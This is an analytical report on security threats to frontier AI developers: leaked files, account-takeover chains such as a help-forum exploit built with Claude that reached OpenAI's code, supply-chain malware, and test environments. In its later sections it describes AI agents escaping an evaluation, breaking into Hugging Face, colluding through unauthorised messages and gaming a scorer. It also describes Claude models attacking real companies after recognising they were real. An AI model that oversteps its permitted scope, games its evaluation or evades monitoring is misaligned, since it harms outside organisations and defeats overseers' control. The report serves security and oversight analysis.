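AI tools may be making such mistakes more common. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), 29 million credentials were leaked on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year. Code written with AI help leaked them at about twice the usual rate. The assistants didn't necessarily cause the difference, because less experienced programmers may rely on them more. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, reported that agents had also put more than 13,000 images, some showing customer records or unreleased features, into public repositories.

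In the cost model, a higher rate of mistakes helps an attacker as much as a cheaper search does. If the chance of exposure doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the threshold for an attacker with an AI agent falls from $100 to $50.

### How harmless items add up

The cost model values each exposure separately, but an attacker may want a document mainly for what it adds to others. Security specialists often make this aggregation argument: items that seem harmless alone can together reveal a product, a schedule or the location of a system. If v(A) is the value of one item and v(A, B) is the value of two together, the argument is that sometimes

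v(A, B) > v(A) + v(B)

Anthropic's drafts may be an example. The blog post described Mythos, an unreleased model, and the retreat file described a place where guests would try unreleased capabilities. Neither document, as reported, connected Mythos with the retreat. A spy who had both could have guessed that the guests might see Mythos, and would have known where to look for people with access to it.

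Finding such connections takes much more work as the number of files grows. A set of 3,000 files contains about 4.5 million pairs, and a person who spent five seconds on each would need about three years of full-time work. In practice, people skim the files and compare only the interesting ones, so they miss connections between dull ones. An AI model can read large batches together, which makes the wider comparison practical. Security Affairs' *19.6 Billion Files Are Sitting Open on the Internet. No Password Required* applies this argument to open storage in general and treats the connections between files as a greater danger than any single file.

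More comparisons also produce more false connections. If one unrelated pair in 100,000 looks connected, comparing every pair among 3,000 files produces about 45 false leads that someone has to check.

The Mythos leak is weak evidence for the aggregation argument, because the draft alone revealed the model's name, its abilities and the plan for its release. The Claude Code leak is slightly stronger evidence, because it added to what outsiders had learned from the draft. Paz found further signs in the code that Anthropic was preparing to launch a model called Capybara, a name the draft had also used for what seemed to be Mythos. Paz also inferred from the code that the company might offer a fast and a slow version.

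### What people did with the leaked material

The Mythos draft led to news stories and forced Anthropic to confirm the model early. Any competitor who read it got some advance notice of Anthropic's plans, but Mythos was public knowledge within weeks anyway. No one is known to have used the retreat file or the parental-leave image, so they seem only to have embarrassed the company.

People immediately copied the Claude Code files across GitHub, and by 1 April Anthropic had used copyright requests to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations. The requests also hit repositories Anthropic hadn't meant to target, and The Star reports that the company later scaled them back significantly. AI isn't known to have helped anyone find the leak, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reports that one programmer used AI tools to rewrite the code in other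 programming languages, and that this version stayed available.

Readers of the code also publicised features that Anthropic had not released. One was Kairos, an agent that would run constantly and take on tasks without being asked. Another tracked when users swore or seemed frustrated. Cherny said the company was undecided about releasing Kairos, so a competitor who read the code accurately could still be wrong about Anthropic's plans. None of these reports links the code to an attack on the company.

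There is no public evidence that criminals used the DeepSeek or 302.ai data either. That is limited reassurance, because someone can copy an exposed file without the owner having a record of it. Thieves, unlike researchers and journalists, also have good reason not to announce what they find.

Credentials are the items people are most likely to try to misuse quickly. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security company Dragos put fake credentials and unique web addresses into about two million prompts to AI services. Outsiders later used the credentials and visited the addresses, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). The experiment shows that people who come across credentials try them, but it doesn't measure how fast someone would exploit an open bucket, because the fakes passed through AI services. A developer can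 cancel a leaked credential once it knows about the leak, but a competitor that has read its source code keeps what it learned.

Leaked information has helped outsiders reach a frontier developer's restricted model at least once. According to Tom's Hardware, the group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April used knowledge from a separate data breach to guess where to find the model.

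## Accounts of employees, contractors and suppliers

An account gives direct access to some things, such as a mailbox, a chat channel or a folder of code. It gives indirect access to others through systems that trust the account or something it controls. An intruder who takes over the account gets all of this access, including access that the owner has forgotten or never knew about.

An account's reach includes everything it can open directly, everything those things can open, and so on. Suppose that an engineer's account opens eight services. One of them is a coding agent that can read 200 code repositories, and one repository contains a credential for a storage bucket with 50,000 files. If asked what the account can reach, the engineer would probably name the eight services, but an intruder who took it over could also get the repositories and the files.

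The engineer's short list is easy to keep up to date because somebody approved each item on it. The long list grows without anyone's approval, as different teams make separate decisions that may each look sensible on their own.

### How single sign-on and coding agents extend an account

Single sign-on lets people use one login for many services. A central system checks each person's identity and confirms it to each service. This mostly makes companies safer, because they can require a strong login in one place and close a single account when a contractor leaves. But an attacker who steals a login can get into every service that person uses it for, and a flaw in the central system can affect every account at once.

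A forum that uses single sign-on has to trust the login system to identify its users, but that trust does not need to be mutual. If the login system mistakenly trusts the forum too, an intruder who controls the forum can use that trust to attack its users' single sign-on accounts.

When an engineer connects a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex to the company's private code, the connection stays in place. An intruder who later takes over the engineer's ChatGPT account can use the agent to read and search the code without logging in to the site that stores it. The agent's activity may look like the engineer's ordinary work.

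Researchers have found two flaws in OpenAI's products that could have given attackers access to companies that use them. In March 2026, SiliconANGLE reported that a flaw in Codex could have exposed the token connecting it to GitHub. An attacker would have gained the most at large companies that give Codex broad permissions across their repositories. The cybersecurity news site The Hacker News described a flaw in ChatGPT's agents for businesses. A single malicious link could have set up an agent inside a victim's company, with a real employee's access and the approval steps switched off. OpenAI has fixed both flaws. Attacks using them would have targeted AI products but would not have required help from AI.

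A developer can limit the damage by giving fewer accounts access to its most valuable code. Suppose that 500 accounts can open a repository, and that intruders have a 0.5% chance of taking over any one of them in a year. If the takeovers are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. Cutting the number of accounts to 50 lowers it to about 22%. The other 450 people would then work more slowly, because they would have to ask for code they used to open themselves.

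The benefit shrinks if one flaw in the login system opens many accounts together. Researchers found such a flaw at OpenAI in July 2026.

### From a support forum to OpenAI's code

The three researchers, Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, work at the security company Hacktron AI and published their account partly under their online names. They explain in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) that they had begun looking for weaknesses at frontier AI companies a few months earlier. After studying OpenAI's services, they suspected that its public help forum could lead further into the company's systems. Another company, Discourse, hosts the forum and makes its software, but visitors could sign in with their OpenAI accounts, and some OpenAI employees had done so.

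On 23 July the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.8 to inspect a component the forum software relied on. Claude found a flaw that the component's makers had repaired the year before. The repair had never reached the forum's version, partly because they had not recorded it as a security fix. *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8 could not turn the flaw into a reliable attack on the standard forum software. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, and the researchers used it to produce a working attack overnight.

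They took control of the forum early on 25 July. A second flaw, in OpenAI's single sign-on system, let them into the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum. Each thing they controlled then opened the next:

| What the researchers controlled | What it opened |
|---|---|
| The help forum | ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in there |
| An employee's account | The employee's Codex agent |
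| The Codex agent | An internal code repository |

To prove that they had got in, they had the employee's Codex, which runs on OpenAI's own model, propose a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code, and then they stopped. The attack, which they had built with Anthropic's model, took less than 72 hours from their first look at the flawed part of the forum software.

The published reports differ in places. The researchers write that they compromised several employees' accounts, while Bradbury mentions only one, perhaps because one was enough for the proof. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) puts the events in June, but Hacktron's own hour-by-hour timeline puts them in July.

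It is less clear how much a hostile intruder could have taken. The researchers call the repository a monorepo, a single store for the code of many projects, so one permission may give access to a lot of code. According to Deutscher, sources told the Wall Street Journal that it contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". If the sources are right, the forum led to the kind of asset that the RAND team consider more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. The researchers deliberately avoided reading anything sensitive, so they can't confirm the sources' account.

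They also point out that people connect ChatGPT and Codex to Slack and email, so those might have been accessible too. Deutscher adds that the same login system manages employees' access to sensitive internal systems. None of these accounts describes the researchers accessing such systems or model weights.

### How OpenAI responded

rootxharsh and colleagues reported the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, on the morning of Saturday 25 July (all times here are UTC). That afternoon they got into the employee's account, added the proof to their report and messaged friends at OpenAI to make sure that somebody saw it. At 22:49 OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part, roughly 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had its own fix ready on Monday.

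That is fast, especially at a weekend, but the 14 hours are counted from the researchers' report, which a real attacker would not have sent. The researchers had controlled the forum since about 05:00 or 06:00, and the route to employees' accounts was still open several hours after their report. Nothing in their timeline suggests that OpenAI had noticed them before they got in touch, so it is unknown how long an intruder who kept quiet could have stayed.

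On 1 September OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500. It said the award "recognizes the OpenAI-side finding, not the actions against Discourse", because its bounty rules had explicitly excluded testing of the forum. Such a rule is reasonable because the forum runs on another company's servers, which OpenAI can't freely invite strangers to attack. But the forum was dangerous because other systems trusted it, whoever owned its servers. Researchers who kept to the rules might never have shown that it led to employees' accounts.

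OpenAI could have dealt with this by testing the forum itself, with Discourse's agreement, or by treating every service that used its login as a possible way in. It now does something close to the second. In *The Defender's Window*, Greg Brockman, the company's president, writes that it uses its models to search continuously for paths an attacker might take, including accounts with too many permissions and "unintentional trust boundaries". He gives no figures for what this search has found.

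As of 19 September, OpenAI had not publicly described the login flaw, according to The Hacker News. Outsiders therefore can't tell how long it had existed, or whether an attack could have started from other services that use the same login.

The size of the reward also attracted attention. *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala) reports that the team spent less than $3,000 on AI use, so the bounty left at least $3,500 for the work of three people. In November, OpenAI raised its top payout to $172,000 including bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). That is about 26 times what Hacktron received, though OpenAI reserves it for exceptional critical findings. A larger bounty may persuade a freelance researcher to report a flaw rather than sell it, but no bounty will outbid a government that wants a rival's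 training methods.

OpenAI has since begun working with the intruders' company, Hacktron, to find vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to a banner on the Hacktron page that hosts Pedhapati and sudi's *Pwning OpenAI Atlas*. Hacktron sells security services and profits from a dramatic story, so its account deserves some caution. But OpenAI confirmed a fix and paid for the finding, so the main facts don't rest on Hacktron's word alone.

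### What the stronger model changed

The case allows an unusually direct comparison of two models because the same people tried to exploit the same flaw with both within about two days. They failed with Opus 4.8 and then succeeded with Opus 5.

One failure and one success could still be luck. Suppose that the models were equally good and that each had a chance s of producing a working attack. The chance that the old one would fail and the new one succeed is then

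s × (1 − s)

This chance is at most 25%, when s is one half. If the new model could always do the job and the old one never could, the chance would be 100%. The result is therefore at least four times as likely under the second assumption as under the first, which is some evidence for the second but not proof.

The comparison also favours Opus 5 in two ways. It was tried second, after the researchers had found the flaw and, according to Deutscher, built a first version of the attack that worked on their own test copy of the forum. People also hear about a new model's success because it makes a good story, while a team that tried Opus 5 on an old problem and failed probably wrote nothing about it.

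AISI's repeated runs on its hardened cyber range don't have the second problem. They involved OpenAI's models rather than Anthropic's, but the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successors makes it more plausible that a new model can succeed where its immediate predecessor failed.

Pedhapati had done a similar job with an earlier Claude Opus model, against an outdated version of the browser software inside the chat app Discord. VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* reports that the work took about a week, 1,765 requests, roughly 20 hours of human guidance and around $2,283. In July the decisive step took one night. The clearest saving was in calendar time, though the two targets are too different for a fair comparison and the costs may have been similar.

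Claude's part in the OpenAI attack was narrower than the headlines suggest. In *Claude Didn’t Hack OpenAI. OpenAI’s OpSec Did*, Trent (2026) argues that Claude helped write the attack on the forum, but people chose the target and exploited the login flaw. In his view, OpenAI's main problem was an ordinary combination of unpatched software and a login system that trusted the wrong thing. The researchers' own account supports much of this. They had the idea that the forum might lead to OpenAI's other services before the Claude session on 23 July, and that idea was the most valuable piece of reconnaissance in the case.

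The 72 hours therefore leave out the months the team spent getting to know the companies it was studying, as well as its earlier experience. Pedhapati had already helped find a serious flaw in OpenAI's browser, and the team had examined the forum software before. A beginner using the same model, Opus 5, probably wouldn't have thought of starting with a help forum. Talos found the same pattern in attackers' logs.

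Trent's argument has a weak point, because a login flaw that can be used only from inside the forum does no harm until somebody gets inside. Anyone could have found the forum flaw since at least the previous year, but no one is publicly known to have used it against OpenAI. Opus 4.8 found the forum flaw, and Opus 5 made it usable. Without the models, the team might have needed much longer or moved on to something else.

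CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* presented the attack as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are. That is fair if "vulnerable" means that a public help forum could lead to private code, since one success is enough to show this. But one success is little evidence of how often a determined attacker would get in, because nobody knows how many other teams tried and failed, at OpenAI or elsewhere.

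An attacker who could sell the contents of such a repository to a competitor for $1 million could afford many failed attempts. If each attempt costs $3,000 in model use alone, the attacker breaks even with one success in about 333. If an attempt also takes three skilled people three days each at $1,000 a day, it costs $12,000, and the attacker needs one success in about 83. Most of that cost is human time, which each new model may reduce.

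The most practical lesson for developers is that an attacker who can't exploit a flaw today can record it and try again when a stronger model comes out. Opus 5 arrived within a day or two of the first failed attempt. A company that leaves a flaw open because nobody has managed to exploit it risks someone succeeding with a future model, whether its own or a competitor's. Bradbury notes that the same flaw affected dozens of other major online services, so many companies were taking this risk without knowing it.

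### Malware on employees' machines

Malware reached some of OpenAI's internal code two months before Hacktron's attack. In May 2026 attackers tampered with TanStack, a collection of free tools that programmers use to build websites. The malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, got on to the devices of two OpenAI employees. The Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying it had seen "credential-focused exfiltration activity", meaning attempts to copy out credentials, in a small number of repositories that the two employees could open.

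OpenAI said that the malware had taken only limited credential material, and that the attackers had not compromised customer data, production systems or intellectual property. An intruder could enter private repositories without compromising intellectual property, because malware of this kind searches for passwords and keys, which are quick to copy and easy to use, and may copy nothing else. But OpenAI's claim is based on its own investigation, and no outsider has published a check of it.

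Limits on the two employees' accounts also restricted the malware. It could reach only the repositories they could open. If they had been able to open every repository, it would have had far more to search.

The Hacker News does not mention the attackers using AI, and they wouldn't have needed it to get in. They attacked a tool that many companies use and collected whatever credentials came back. AI could be more useful afterwards, for working out which of thousands of stolen credentials belong to an AI developer and what each one gives access to. The attacker in Mexico used GPT-4.1 for this kind of sorting, but there is no evidence that the TanStack attackers did the same.

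Other attackers use AI tools as bait. The Hacker News reported in June that a tool for using Codex remotely, with more than 29,000 downloads a week, had been sending its users' Codex login tokens to an attacker for a month. The tool worked as advertised, and its public source code contained nothing suspicious. A month earlier, a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy model had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. It was downloaded 244,000 times and installed software that steals information from Windows machines. Download counts often include automated downloads, so the number of victims was probably much smaller. Neither report names a frontier developer's employee among the victims. But employees at these companies try out new AI tools as part of their job, and a stolen Codex token can give an attacker access to any code its owner has connected.

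Account controls do not protect what people hear at work. In October 2026 police arrested a former OpenAI employee whom prosecutors accuse of hiding a recording device in the company's San Francisco offices. The case has not come to trial. If the accusation is true, the method required neither a stolen account nor an AI model. This fits the view of RAND's specialists that spying through people is feasible for attackers at every level of capability.

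### Suppliers and contractors

A developer can set the rules for its own employees' accounts, but it has less control over its suppliers' accounts. It can't see most of what happens on a supplier's systems, so it may learn of an intrusion only when the supplier reports it.

How much an attacker gains by breaching a supplier depends on the data the supplier holds. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an intruder had copied data from Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used the website for OpenAI's programming interface. The data included customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. The main risk to customers was phishing, because someone who knows that a person uses OpenAI's interface, and in which city, can write a more convincing fake message. A language model would make such messages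 easier to write, but nobody has documented that AI played a part in the intrusion itself, which Mixpanel attributed to phishing by text message.

Suppliers of training data hold more sensitive material. In March 2026 attackers published tampered versions of LiteLLM, free software that lets a program use models from many developers through one connection. These versions collected credentials from the machines on which they were installed. LiteLLM was an attractive target because its users tend to store keys for several AI services in one place. Thieves took data from one of the affected companies, Mercor, which pays specialists to write and check training material for AI developers.

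A data company's files may reveal which skills a developer is trying to teach its next model and how it judges the model's answers. Those details would show much more about the developer's training methods than a customer list would. The developer may have guarded the same information carefully on its own systems. The public record doesn't establish whether the attackers used AI.

The group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April combined two weaknesses at suppliers. One member worked for a contractor and had legitimate access to Anthropic's systems, according to the online article *Anthropic’s ‘Too Dangerous To Release’ AI Model Was Accessed By Discord Group*. A separate data breach, reportedly the one at Mercor, also helped the group. The group guessed where to find Mythos from the way Anthropic had named earlier models. The online article is a weak source, but its main point agrees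 with the account in Tom's Hardware.

If all this is right, tampered software at one company led to stolen files at a second, which helped outsiders find a restricted model belonging to a third. No one planned the whole sequence. The people who tampered with LiteLLM probably weren't thinking of Mythos, and the group that used Mythos was interested in trying unreleased models. Each step was ordinary, and there is no sign that anyone used an AI model to make the guess. But an AI model can easily guess a name from a pattern, and an attacker could have one try thousands of variations.

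The contractor's permissions should have blocked access even for someone who guessed the model's location. Relying on a location that outsiders can work out is another case of security through obscurity. The permissions apparently covered a model that the worker had no reason to use, and Anthropic could have limited each contractor's account to the models named in the contract. Such limits take effort to maintain when a company releases models often and its contractors' tasks keep changing, which may explain why broad permissions are common. But Mythos warranted that effort, because Anthropic had chosen to restrict it for what it could do.

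Unconfirmed reports in June 2026 claimed that someone was reselling access to Mythos meant for outside testers. Limits on permissions would not prevent such resale, because the seller would be authorized to use the model. Developers also cannot stop giving outsiders access, because a testing firm such as Irregular has to use a model to examine it. A developer can issue a separate credential to each person instead of one to each firm, and watch for a credential that starts being used at odd hours, from new places or for unfamiliar tasks.

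Credentials can also leak through the AI services that employees and contractors use for everyday work. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix broken code may paste in a key with it. Outsiders obtained Dragos's fake credentials this way, but the experiment did not involve a frontier developer's staff and does not show whether AI helped anyone find them.

Developers can defend themselves the same way, by planting fake credentials in private repositories and suppliers' folders. Employees have no reason to log in with these, so any attempt to do so is a strong sign of an intruder. This method might not have detected Hacktron's researchers, who avoided reading anything sensitive, but it would probably expose malware that copies every key it finds, as soon as somebody tried the keys.

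## The systems on which models are tested

The evaluation environment, where developers test a model before they sell it, is an unusual peripheral system because some of the tests involve breaking into practice targets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) points out that a test network of fictional companies can look low-risk because nothing inside it is real.

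The models that run there are real, however, and often the developer's strongest. Developers test them because nobody yet knows their limits. Testers also tend to remove some safeguards, because they learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for an attacker who got past it. Anthropic removed its filters and monitoring for such tests but kept the models' safety training, while OpenAI also reduced its models' tendency to refuse.

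Outside suppliers run some of the tests, so the developer has to trust their systems as well as its own. CyberScoop reports that the models tested at Irregular, the security firm that assessed GPT-6 Astra, included some that Anthropic and OpenAI had not made public.

An outsider who found a weakness in an evaluation environment could steal credentials from it, or use an unreleased model with few safeguards. The group that reached Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's environment in April came close to doing the latter. But the model under test can also exploit the weakness itself, without any outside attacker. Ordinary test systems don't have this problem because the software on them doesn't search for weaknesses to exploit.

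### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their evaluation environment and broke into Hugging Face. They were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) covers that company's response.

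| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to reach the internet and fails |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at around this time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights on an internal service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
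| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; OpenAI finds the intrusion, makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Agents read 956 of OpenAI's own stored secrets; OpenAI begins stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion |
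| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said in updates to its first statement that the agents had also used one account on each of four other services.

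The 956 secrets came from an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that was separate from the attack on Hugging Face and didn't contribute to it. Stored secrets are typically credentials for programs, and the ones the agents read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The agents also changed OpenAI's cloud set-up in a way that may have opened part of the test infrastructure to the internet. A model under test can therefore create an opening for an outsider, although OpenAI doesn't report that anyone used this one.

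OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the two groups found that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages without authorisation and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR called the incident "orders of magnitude larger and more complex" than earlier cases of agents misbehaving, according to Defense One (2026).

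The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers, and attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could exploit it. In both accounts, the agents sought Hugging Face's data only to get a better score.

Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July (METR, 2026). The account of the earlier warnings and the 956 secrets therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, but the company hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its key findings.

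### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI had at least three opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the first two, which were the internal team's observations in May and a monitoring tool's alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The staff on call correctly identified which test had triggered the alert, but advised that the test didn't need to stop.

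That decision is easier to understand because the models in ExploitGym are supposed to attack things, so signs of an attack look normal. Irregular has the same difficulty, which it compares to "finding a needle in a highly suspicious haystack", because ordinary security tools flag most of what the models in its own tests are meant to do.

By 5 July staff had found that someone or something had taken over an internal service, and they repaired it within about a day. But the leaders of the incident response did not yet realize that the agents had been sharing discoveries with one another. They restarted the tests on 7 July with the known flaw closed and the same models running, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

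OpenAI's training and testing had encouraged this persistence. During training, some models had earned rewards for solutions they reached by unapproved means. OpenAI then tested them on ExploitGym, which includes tasks that may be impossible. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one ((0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700)).

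Agents that had longer to work were also more likely to join the discussion. A developer could reduce the risk by removing impossible tasks and setting tighter limits, but OpenAI had set generous limits to find out the most its models could do.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself, using a monitoring system that sorts security alerts with a language model. The company then used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It had to use an open-weight model because commercial models blocked its requests. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

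Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its own network. The agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On that schedule, the test would have stopped by about 13:00, well before the agents read the secrets.

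The new rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June, when staff knew what had caused the alert and considered it acceptable. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is encouraging, but the company expanded the monitoring after studying this incident, so a better test would be an escape that the monitoring's designers had not seen.

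### The configuration error at Irregular

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar behaviour. It found that Claude had broken into real organisations during tests at Irregular, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day.

The prompts given to Claude described a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the scenario that caused the most trouble, in which the model had to help a malicious employee get at a company's data. Irregular's engineers made up a name for the company and failed to notice that it matched a real web domain. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it targeted the real domain.

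Other developers used the same supplier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta had also compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. Meta said that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google's case became public in September. Gemini had got into three companies' servers in May, reportedly without retrieving any information, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

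Anthropic has published the most detail. It first identified three incidents, each with a different model:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the company with the matching name in four runs. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the target was real in all four runs and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to go further into that company's systems.
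- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The developers and their supplier agree that nobody intended the models to attack real companies, but accounts of the internet connection differ. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, and OpenAI and Meta call it a misconfiguration. According to a source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the connection was there to make the tests realistic, and the companies hadn't fully agreed on how to run them. Whichever account is right, checking the connection before the tests would have revealed the problem. Irregular usually has to deliver results in two or three days, which leaves little time for such checks.

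The incidents were rare as a share of all tests, but a developer that runs many tests can't assume it will avoid them. Anthropic's three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a round of 5,000 runs has a 19% chance of producing at least one intrusion, and ten such rounds have an 88% chance. These estimates treat the runs as independent, which they weren't, since four of the six runs came from one badly named company.

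A developer also can't count on noticing such incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in August, after a much larger search, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January.

AISI caught a problem sooner on a connection that it had opened on purpose. OpenAI (2026) describes a test that AISI began on 25 July, in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the permitted targets. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. Three days is far shorter than seven months, though an agent can still do a lot in that time.

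### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

In July, Anthropic thought that telling Claude more clearly which systems were off limits might have prevented the intrusions. This looked less promising in September, when Anthropic reported that it had edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the targets were real, and the model still took offensive actions. Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow, because they kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

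Anthropic therefore needed controls that work whatever the model concludes about its surroundings. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one, an automatic filter that looks for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also checked the environments it runs itself and found several configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

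In October, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This was in response to Claude submitting real online forms and working around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in everyday use inside the company, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

The suspension should prevent a repeat of the Irregular error in Anthropic's own tests, because a model without an internet connection can't stray on to someone else's website. It offers less protection against a model that can break out of its test environment. OpenAI's evaluation environment had no direct internet connection either. The suspension also covers only evaluations, and some of the October cases occurred in everyday use.

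Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may seem less dangerous than it would be when attackers use it. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential for this reason. A developer could instead copy parts of the web into a closed network, but keeping the copy convincing and up to date takes work, and a capable model may notice the difference.

### What the incidents imply about human attackers

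Nobody set out to attack Hugging Face, but Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told the Black Hat security conference in August that criminals would deliberately use groups of agents like these for such attacks "in the near future", according to Axios. OpenAI repeated the warning in its technical report and added that these attacks would be more sophisticated than what its own agents did.

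Horatau (2026) argues in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that the incident was mainly a failure of ordinary security. Engineers who build closed environments for dangerous code have assumed for decades that something will eventually get out, and planned for it. In Horatau's view, OpenAI took a model trained to exploit weaknesses and put it in an environment that wasn't built to contain hostile code, so the result shows more about the environment than about the model.

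To see how far this objection goes, it helps to split an outsider's chance of success into two parts:

P(success) = P(getting in) × P(spreading, once in)

The agents were certain to have a foothold inside OpenAI's network, because OpenAI had put them there and given them tools. The 956 secrets therefore suggest only that an intruder who already had a foothold in the test environment could have gone much further in July. They are not evidence of how hard it would have been to get that foothold. Hacktron's researchers, who started from a public forum in the same month, provide better evidence of that.

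At Hugging Face, though, the agents began as outsiders, with no account from the company's staff and no access to its source code. Horatau's criticism of OpenAI's environment explains how the agents got onto the internet, but not why they succeeded against another company's servers. This is the part of the incident that best supports Dalton's prediction.

Even there, the agents had advantages that most criminals lack, the first of which was computing power. OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its paying customers can, and it has not published what this cost. AISI's hardened cyber range offers a very rough guide, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run there cost $168. If each of the 700 agents had cost that much, the attack would have cost about $118,000, though the true figure might be several times higher or lower. A novice could not afford $118,000, but a government or a successful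 extortion gang could.

The agents' second advantage was the prototype, which no outsider could use. This advantage matters less now than it did in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, ran code on a Hugging Face server by reusing a method that the prototype's agents had found. OpenAI's newer models have since solved the AISI range, which GPT-5.6 Sol could not solve.

The third was the lack of safeguards. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the test when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is reassuring about accidents but a poor guide to deliberate attacks, because it measures how often a model strays from its task, and a criminal would assign the attack as the task. OpenAI's filters for dangerous requests are more relevant. The company says they would have flagged the agents' work, but they don't apply to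 open-weight models.

A human attacker might do better than the agents in other respects. The agents put most of their effort into deceiving an automatic scorer, and OpenAI saw little sign that they tried to hide from human reviewers. A human attacker would have no scorer to deceive and could put that effort into staying hidden and choosing what to steal, so Hugging Face might have taken longer to notice the attack.

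The Irregular cases confirm that an agent can break into a poorly defended site without anyone directing it, but they are weak evidence about well-defended systems. Irregular says that the site with the matching name lacked several common protections and that most frontier models could easily have exploited it. Irregular has an interest in playing down the incident, but Anthropic also says that Claude used only basic techniques. A frontier developer with many old websites and test servers may still own some that are no better protected.

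Dalton's prediction is therefore more convincing about what attackers will be able to do than about when they will do it. In the best-documented criminal campaigns, including the one in Mexico, a person was still directing the attack. Running hundreds of agents for days also takes money and someone to check their results.

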